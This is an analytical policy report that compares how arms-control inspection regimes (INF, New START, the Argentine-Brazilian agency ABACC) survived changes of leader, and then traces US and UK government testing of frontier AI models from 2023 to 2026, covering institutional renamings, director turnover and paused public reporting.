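| Test | Agreed Framework | JCPOA | Memorandum of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stays in force | Until late 2002, almost two years after Bush took office | The United States renounced it in 2018; the Europeans restored UN sanctions in 2025 | Abandoned in practice within two months |
| Access continues | At the frozen plants until December 2002 | Nearly complete until February 2021, then shrinking | Never began at the bombed sites |
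| Findings still reported | Yes, until the inspectors left | Yes, though with less and less to report | No inspections took place under it |
| Parties accept the findings | Yes, on the freeze | Trump set aside favourable findings; Iran later rejected unfavourable ones | Never tested |

The JCPOA failed the tests in an unusual order. The United States stopped treating the inspectors' findings as a reason to stay in the agreement and then withdrew, but Iran continued to give inspectors access for almost three years. Iran wanted the other governments to see that it had been wronged, and the inspectors could provide its best evidence. It restricted their access after it had largely given up on being rewarded for compliance.

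Neither side seriously disputed the IAEA's reports on the North Korean freeze. The deal collapsed over enrichment. The agency had almost nothing to report on that because the 1994 negotiators had postponed wider inspections until the reactors were nearly ready. Washington had to rely on its own intelligence, which North Korea could deny and in which American officials later had less confidence. Earlier access to undeclared sites might have uncovered the centrifuges while Clinton was still in office, or at least given his successor findings that did not come from an American agency.

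## Inspection run by the parties themselves: the United States and Russia, Argentina and Brazil

The United States and Russia verified compliance with their missile treaties by inspecting each other, with no outside agency involved. Their joint commissions could make decisions only if both sides agreed. Argentina and Brazil also inspect each other, through a small joint agency, but the IAEA checks their nuclear material as well.

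Neither arrangement depends on one chief monitor's judgement, so a government cannot change the findings by having one official removed, or dismiss them as one official's bias. But if the parties disagree about the facts, they may have no neutral finding to turn to.

### How the INF inspections worked

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the two sides declared 31 American and 133 Soviet facilities, and inspectors checked them all during a 90-day baseline period. Over three years, inspectors also watched the destruction of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles.

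After that, the main worry was that somebody would bring the missiles back. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to declared sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over thirteen years. Up to 30 inspectors from each side also permanently monitored a missile factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

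Official counts of the inspections conflict. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Steven Steiner, the American representative on the treaty's joint commission, said the United States had conducted 540 inspections and the other side 311. Five days earlier, the State Department had given the figures as 851 and 540. Steiner's two figures add up to 851, so the department probably mistook the total for the American share. Both sides went well over the quota of 185 because it covered only short-notice visits.

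The joint commission met 26 times in those thirteen years. It first wrote detailed inspection procedures, which the parties later amended 16 times. In 2001 Steiner thanked his Russian counterpart, Mikhail Strel'tsov, for 13 years of work together on the commission. So at least some of the people who settled practical problems stayed while presidents changed. This probably made those changes less disruptive, although nobody can test that with a single treaty.

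The inspections also survived the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, a much bigger break than a change of government. The treaty's bans then applied to twelve successor states, four of which (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine) took over the active work of implementing it. American inspectors kept visiting all four.

The inspections stopped on 31 May 2001 because the treaty provided for only thirteen years of them. The ban on missiles had no end date, so each side then had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

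### Leaders who came and went

| | INF Treaty (in force 1988–2019) | New START (in force 2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| New US presidents | George H. W. Bush 1989, Clinton 1993, George W. Bush 2001, Obama 2009, Trump 2017 | Trump 2017, Biden 2021, Trump 2025 |
| New Soviet or Russian leaders | Yeltsin 1991, Putin 2000, Medvedev 2008, Putin 2012 | Putin 2012 |
| How it ended | US withdrawal in August 2019 | Russian suspension in February 2023, expiry in February 2026 |

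Turnover alone did not end the INF Treaty, which outlasted nine changes of leader. Four of the five changes in Washington brought in a president from the other party.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave that date in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. He said Russia first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test might have passed as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile's range was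 less than 480 kilometres.

Inspectors might have missed this even if their visits had continued after 2001. They checked declared sites for known types of missile, whereas Coats based his case on comparing flight tests.

The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. In October 2016 it called a meeting of the joint commission, held in mid-November, a week after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The meeting made no progress, and neither did another in December 2017. That month a senior State Department official still described the treaty as a pillar of international security, so the new administration at first kept its predecessor's aim of bringing Russia back into compliance.

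Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that he would withdraw from the INF Treaty, five months after he left the Iran deal. John Bolton, his new national security adviser, had argued against the treaty years earlier. Trump also complained that it did not bind China, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) noted. In December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply with the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and left six months later.

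Russia's missile endangered the treaty, and the new president and his adviser partly explain why it ended in 2019. Obama had known of the violation for years and kept the United States in the treaty. But a different successor might also have withdrawn, since Russia had begun deploying the missile by the time Trump took office.

A neutral inspector might have been useful in January 2019. Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded the missile's destruction. They argued, correctly, that looking at a stationary canister would not reveal how far a missile could fly. But both accusations depended on technical facts, and the treaty gave only the accusers authority to establish them. An outside body would have needed flight data and access to both launchers,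 which the two governments might well have refused.

### Counting warheads under New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect the following February. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

Each government sent the other a full set of numbers twice a year, down to the number of warheads on missiles at each base. Between these updates, it notified the other when, for example, a missile moved or went into storage. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so that American satellites could watch. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifying number, which let the other side track it from the factory to its destruction.

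Inspectors checked whether the numbers were true. Each side could make ten Type One visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight Type Two visits to places that held only non-deployed ones. On a Type One visit to a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them.

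Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one in ten of Russia's missiles carried more warheads than declared, and the inspectors chose at random, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. If only one in fifty did, the chance would be about 18 per cent, rising to 64 per cent over five years. The inspections could expose widespread cheating fairly quickly, but a few extra warheads might go unnoticed for years.

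The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day, by early 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021). Inspections stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. The two sides together were allowed 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years, so they must have used nearly all of their quota, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and Trump became president in 2017.

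A change of US president kept New START in force in 2021. The treaty was due to expire on 5 February, and the Trump administration had not agreed to an extension. Joe Biden took office on 20 January, and two weeks later he and Russia agreed to the single five-year extension that the treaty allowed.

### Suspension and expiry

After the extension, the two sides discussed restarting inspections but could not agree on how. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of a visit, and Russia barred inspectors from all its sites under the treaty. Russia complained that the American terms gave the United States "unilateral advantages", and had repeatedly protested that its inspectors and flight crews faced visa and travel problems. The joint commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia called off the meeting the day before, at first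 describing this as a postponement, and later blamed American policy on Ukraine.

Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications a week later but promised to respect the limits. The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications.

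The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows the damage. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The department had high confidence that Russia did not go far over the limit in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department could not tell because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

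Turnover explains almost none of this. Putin had been president since 2012, and Biden had extended the treaty. The pandemic stopped the inspections, and the war in Ukraine kept them from restarting. A negotiator who stays in government may also stop wanting the agreement. Medvedev, who had signed the treaty and was now deputy chair of Russia's security council, had become one of the government's harshest voices. In February 2026 he responded to Trump's call for a better deal by saying there would never be a treaty on such terms, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

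The American election of 2024 may have affected how New START ended. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump's administration never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. His officials wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. Another president might have accepted Putin's offer, but it concerned the limits and would not in itself have brought back inspectors.

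*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither understanding is known to include a right to count warheads.

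*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) compares six arms agreements, including the INF Treaty and New START, and concludes that agreements last longer when they are flexible, usually through withdrawal clauses or end dates. These two treaties are weak evidence for that. Both had a withdrawal clause, but the INF Treaty had no end date and lasted 31 years, while New START had one and lasted 15. An end date may make a treaty easier to sign, because each side knows it can reconsider. But the treaty will lapse unless whoever is in office at the time agrees to replace it.

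The same article points out that a collapse of the INF Treaty would have been a personal blow to Reagan and Gorbachev. That helps explain why they made it work in its first years, but the treaty lasted for just over thirty years after Reagan left office.

### How negotiating skill is lost

For most of the period from 1987 to 2010, work on each treaty helped train people for the next. The inspection rules of START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, drew heavily on the INF Treaty, and New START used a simpler and cheaper version of them. Nikolai Sokov, who co-wrote the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's report on negotiating verification, worked on the INF Treaty, START I and START II for Moscow.

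The United States and Russia went through an earlier gap, signing no treaty with new inspection rules between 1993 and 2010, but START I inspections continued until late 2009, so officials on both sides still had current experience of inspections. Now no such treaty is in force, the joint commission has stopped meeting, and the last inspections took place in 2020. An official who was 45 when Obama and Medvedev signed New START in 2010 is now about 61.

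Documents preserve some of the knowledge. The START I inspection protocol alone is 74 pages long, and anyone can read it, but it is less useful for learning why the negotiators rejected another wording or how much intrusion a base commander will tolerate. For example, someone who has stood in front of a covered missile knows which warhead covers make counting easy and which make it nearly impossible. A newcomer might accept a vague rule on covers and discover the problem at the first inspection.

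A future treaty would probably also require skills that the old negotiators never needed. Mayhew and colleagues expect the next agreements to cover warheads in storage as well as those on missiles. Warheads are small and hard to track by satellite, and inspectors would need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. One method is to use the radiation measured from a real warhead as a template. A device would compare other objects with the template and show only whether they match. Researchers have built such systems, but no treaty has used one.

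The Vienna Center proposes that governments record what former negotiators know and pass it on, run more workshops and simulated negotiations, and revive cooperation between nuclear weapons laboratories. It also wants them to fund international work on verifying disarmament, including a United Nations expert group due to start in 2027. At the center's own three-day workshop on verification, 25 people from around the world practised negotiating checks on warheads.

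These proposals are sensible, but they rest on the judgement of experienced people, not on any measurement of lost skill. The center also runs training courses, so it has an interest in recommending more of them. Three days of simulation cannot replace years on a joint commission. But the INF negotiators had no earlier US-Soviet inspections of missile bases to copy, and they still reached an agreement. Lost skill is likely to make the next treaty slower and more prone to mistakes, but Washington and Moscow have no treaty today because they disagree about which countries and weapons a new one should cover.

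### Whether an outsider would help

When two governments inspect each other, no third party can settle their disputes. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, examined 19 agreements since the First World War and scored how much authority each delegated to a treaty body or international organisation. The overall score was only weakly related to success, but agreements that involved a third state or an international organisation did much better. Lippert rated eight of the nine agreements with a third state as fully successful, compared with one of the ten without. The INF Treaty, which he included because it also banned conventionally armed missiles, scored 0.25 out of nine for delegation and half marks for success.

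The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of outsiders. Two of the eight successes concern the demilitarised islands of Svalbard and Åland, where governments gave up much less than two nuclear powers would. Lippert also counts the 2008 peace plan for Georgia as a success, although Russian troops never left the country's two breakaway regions. Governments that already expect to cooperate may also be more willing to let an outsider in.

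### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium, and neither had joined the NPT. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Brazil's armed forces ran their own nuclear programme, outside international inspection. Military governments gave up power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985.

The first civilian presidents after military rule, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, began visiting each other's nuclear sites. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín to a Brazilian navy enrichment centre the following year. Both had left office by 1990, before there was any inspection agreement. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, went further. Collor in particular wanted civilian control over the military's nuclear work, and in September 1990 he ceremonially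 closed a deep shaft that the military had dug for a possible nuclear test.

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, using the same kind of bookkeeping that the IAEA applies in Iran. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and join ABACC only for particular missions.

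A four-member commission, with two members from each government, runs ABACC. A small permanent secretariat does the daily work, and the post of secretary alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian. The senior official therefore changes unusually often, but this does little harm because everyone expects it and the commission holds the real authority. The short term also makes it pointless for either government to put much effort into getting its own candidate appointed.

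In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement. It requires the IAEA to reach its own conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication of ABACC's work. The agreement did not take effect until March 1994, after Collor had resigned during his impeachment trial. Böhmelt found that treaties are vulnerable to a change of leader during this kind of delay, but Collor's successor, Itamar Franco, completed the process.

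### Presidents who disliked each other

ABACC has outlasted fourteen changes of president, seven in each country, not counting Argentina's brief interim presidents in the crisis of 2001. If each change had carried a one-in-ten risk of ending the agency, its chance of lasting this long would have been about 23 per cent. With a risk of one in fifty, the chance would have been about 75 per cent. The lower risk looks more plausible, though the inference is weaker because ABACC attracts attention partly for having survived.

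Two pairs of Argentine and Brazilian presidents have been openly hostile. During Argentina's 2019 presidential campaign, Alberto Fernández visited Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in prison. Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, warned Argentines against electing Fernández and stayed away from his inauguration. By 2023 the political sides had reversed, with Lula again president of Brazil. Javier Milei called him a corrupt communist during Argentina's campaign that year, and Lula did not attend Milei's inauguration. In July 2024 Milei travelled to Brazil to appear with Bolsonaro and did not meet Lula.

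Neither quarrel is known to have stopped the inspections, which a few accountants and engineers can carry out without the presidents speaking to each other. Milei and Lula were both still in office in 2026, and neither had targeted ABACC. A hostile president would gain little by leaving the agency. Withdrawal would make the IAEA's independent role more prominent, alarm the other country and endanger a reputation that helps both countries buy nuclear technology.

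New START inspections were harder to shield from politics than ABACC's. American officers were counting warheads that Russia might use against the United States, while the United States was arming a country that Russia had invaded. Argentina and Brazil have had trade disputes and hostility between their presidents, but no comparable conflict since ABACC began. ABACC's record shows that inspections can survive personal hostility between leaders, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would survive a war.

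### Doubts about ABACC's independence

The main criticism of ABACC is that the governments it inspects also fund it, appoint its commission and employ most of its inspectors. An Argentine inspector who found a serious problem in Brazil would report it to a body where Brazil holds half the seats.

Rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was supposed to solve this problem by giving each country a reason to watch the other closely, but as relations improved they acquired shared interests. Neither has accepted the additional protocol. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, has in effect accepted a regional arrangement like theirs as an alternative to the protocol when deciding on sales of enrichment technology. Both countries therefore benefit if outsiders regard ABACC as strict, and neither gains much by embarrassing the other.

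The IAEA's role is the best answer to this criticism. In 2004 the IAEA and Brazil disagreed over a new enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges, saying that it wanted to protect its technology, and the IAEA wanted to see more. They agreed that inspectors would see more of the connecting pipes but not the centrifuges. The IAEA could press Brazil on this without asking Argentina's permission. But Brazil had declared this plant, and neither the IAEA nor the Argentine-Brazilian agency has the additional protocol's tools for finding an undeclared one.

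Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine is a harder test. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for nuclear material used in naval propulsion, because inspectors cannot board a submarine at sea. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA about these procedures in 2022. Argentina has a stake in the result, since material outside normal inspection for years would weaken the assurance ABACC was set up to provide.

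### The four tests

| Test | INF Treaty | New START | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stays in force | For 31 years | For the full 15 years it allowed | Since December 1991 |
| Access continues | Until 2001, as planned | Until 2020 | Yes |
| Findings still reported | Each government reported on the other | Yes, but with little Russian data after February 2023 | Yes, with no public accusation of diversion |
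| Parties accept the findings | Largely, until the dispute over the 9M729 | Largely, until 2022 | Yes |

The two missile treaties did well on the first test, but the dates in the table don't show the long periods without inspections. The INF Treaty had no inspections for 18 of its 31 years, and New START had none in its last six.

Reporting under New START lasted longer than inspectors' access. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it required the president to report every January on whether Russia was complying. Administrations of both parties produced these reports, even when they had less and less information about Russian warheads to include. Domestic law thus ensured that part of a chief monitor's job was done. But the reports were one party's judgement of the other, and Russia had no reason to accept them. When Washington declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, Moscow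 replied that the United States was to blame.

ABACC looks best on all four tests, but it has had an easier job. It has never publicly reported that Argentina or Brazil diverted nuclear material, so nobody knows whether its commission would allow such a finding or whether the accused government would accept it.

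## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain, 2023–2026

ABACC's inspectors work under two treaties, but government testing of AI models began with far less legal backing. In November 2023 the United States and Britain each announced an institute to check models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies gave the institutes access voluntarily, under memoranda with little or no legal force. The governing party has since changed in both countries, and the American institute has been renamed twice.

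### What the governments and companies agreed

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on joint testing of AI models on 1 April 2024. Donelan left office that July, when the Conservatives lost the general election. Raimondo left in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

A headline in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described the institutes as working "seamlessly with each other". The terms were more cautious. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), introduces nearly every joint activity with the words "intend to". The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, do research together and exchange information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. They would also explore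 lending each other staff. The only item that would be easy to check was at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model.

The summary includes no end date, notice period or way to settle disputes. Governments usually choose such wording to avoid legal obligations, so the memorandum is almost certainly a political commitment.

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the US Commerce Department. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute would then suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.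 *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A court might still enforce particular clauses, for example on trade secrets, but NIST announced no penalty for a company that withheld a model.

These published terms include no promise to tell the public what the tests found. The IAEA's director general reports to the agency's Board, some of whose members would protest if the reports stopped. The American institute had no such board. Its director answered to the head of NIST, who answered to the commerce secretary, who answered to the president. In her statement to MPs, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), Donelan did say that Britain's institute would share its progress with the world, but this was British policy, and the United States had not agreed to do the same.

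### A new president and a new name

Elizabeth Kelly directed the American institute when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with it. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order that had led to the institute's creation. Kelly left in February 2025, but the institute continued to operate.

In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, CAISI also took on reviewing foreign models and representing the United States in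 international talks on AI governance.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted more testing, was fairly relaxed about this. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its president, Brad Carson, welcomed CAISI's focus on evaluating models and finding security flaws. He thought the main problem would be getting CAISI enough money and authority.

For the next year Carson looked right. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. In November it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Kelly's agreements, by contrast, had been about American models.

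CAISI's stated aims had moved in the same direction. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its five focus areas, none of which used the word "safety" (NIST, 2026, slides). They included spreading the use of AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He held the post for four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Mitchell's sources said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

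The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow unrestricted military use of its models. The Post's account is more plausible than the department's because it gives a reason for the reversal, while the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. It is reasonable to object to people testing the models of a company they have just left, but the department could have met that objection by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

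Chris Fall, who replaced him, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, but the department's statement that Mitchell quoted in April had introduced him simply as CAISI's next director.

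Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, also took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the news items NIST listed in early December did not include an appointment.

By then the centre had changed its name again. In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017, used the new term by the end of that month. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its main tasks look much the same in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation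 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still makes voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Testing and new agreements

Companies gave the centre more access under Trump than they had under Biden. On 5 May 2026, with Fall newly in charge, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements. Developers often handed over versions with weakened safeguards, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

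CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion of testing a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

The Commerce Department soon deleted its announcement of the three new agreements and redirected visitors to CAISI's general site, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Nobody has reported that any of the agreements ended, but outsiders lost one of the few official descriptions of what the companies had accepted.

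In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, within a week of its release. They ran it in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

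Like the inspectors in the storehouse example, the testers had to draw conclusions from a small sample. A model with a true success rate of one in three would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 10 per cent of the time. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They also warned that their test network had no defenders and contained a deliberate path for attackers. Another chief monitor could have dismissed the single success as a fluke or called the model a serious danger. Because the institutes published their numbers, readers could judge the conclusion themselves.

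### The order to pause public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Participation is voluntary. According to Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to design a classified set of tests and decide which models it covered. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd did not list CAISI, which had been running such tests for well over a year, among those given the work.

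A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

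One argument for more secrecy was that a detailed report on a model skilled at finding security flaws could show attackers which tasks to give it. Anthropic had at first kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding such flaws. But testers can report results without such details. The testers of Kimi K3 gave scores without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

The pause was also incomplete. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the Journal's report, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July. Both models are Chinese, and the text of the Kimi K3 report does not name the leading American models whose results it gives. No later public report on a particular model has come to light. The centre still issues general guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until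 February 2027. Such guidance is useful to other testers but does not show how a company's model performed.

The White House has also been secretive about its rules. It discussed a framework for the voluntary reviews with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, but only the participants were to see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

### Questions from Congress

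Senator Ted Budd raised the matter in June, although the Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August. In a letter dated 26 June, which his office released four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he urged Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish again as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the administration's security aims, so his objection is hard to dismiss as partisan.

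On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department did not disclose the security concern behind its order. Later accounts described the concern as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies judge evidence of such concerns, what part the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) plays and how a company can challenge a decision (U.S. Senate, 2026).

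Two days later Jim Banks, a Republican senator, sent the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questions about the oversight of unreleased models, according to Banks's office in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Neither he nor Budd addressed his letter to the head of CAISI. They evidently thought other people were making the decisions.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the most detailed questions about the centre itself on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the reported removal of both Burns and Fall, the deletion of documents about company agreements and the block on reports. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's 2025 AI plan, CAISI was to publish such findings "as appropriate", which left officials free to withhold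 them. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. No public reply has come to light, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement.

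Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the arrangement reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point about attention, because in June the centre lost part of its job to agencies with better access to the president, and staff in the White House might have heard in time to object. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, said it was considering how the government could independently check companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. CAISSI already does some of that work, and its staff could more easily tell him so if they worked in the White House.

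The record so far is less encouraging about independence. If Reuters' dates are right, Cairncross had been invited to help run the centre about two months before he told it to stop publishing. Nor has anyone reported an increase in the centre's $10 million annual budget, although an increase may take more than a few months to arrange.

A legal duty to report would protect the centre better than either distance from the president or closeness to him. The Senate's reporting requirement for New START worked under presidents of both parties, but Congress has imposed no comparable duty to publish the results of AI tests. The five Democratic senators asked for a framework in law, but the questions in their letter were more about decisions on access to models than about publishing findings.

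### The British institute

Britain changed its governing party six months before the United States did. The new Labour government kept the institute and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), a change of emphasis similar to the one Lutnick made that June. At least three ministers have been responsible for it: Donelan, Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall. None is reported to have removed its director after four days, as happened in the United States.

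The clearest difference between the American centre and the British institute is their budgets. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies about $80 million a year for the British institute. If a tester costs $250,000 a year, including computing, the American budget would pay for 40 testers and the British one for 320. These are not the real staff numbers, but in a centre of 40 people, losing three senior officials to another office would matter a good deal.

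Size may protect AISI, as it seems to protect international organisations, because a larger staff can keep testing and publishing when ministers change. But British governments of both parties may have given AISI more money because they already wanted it to last.

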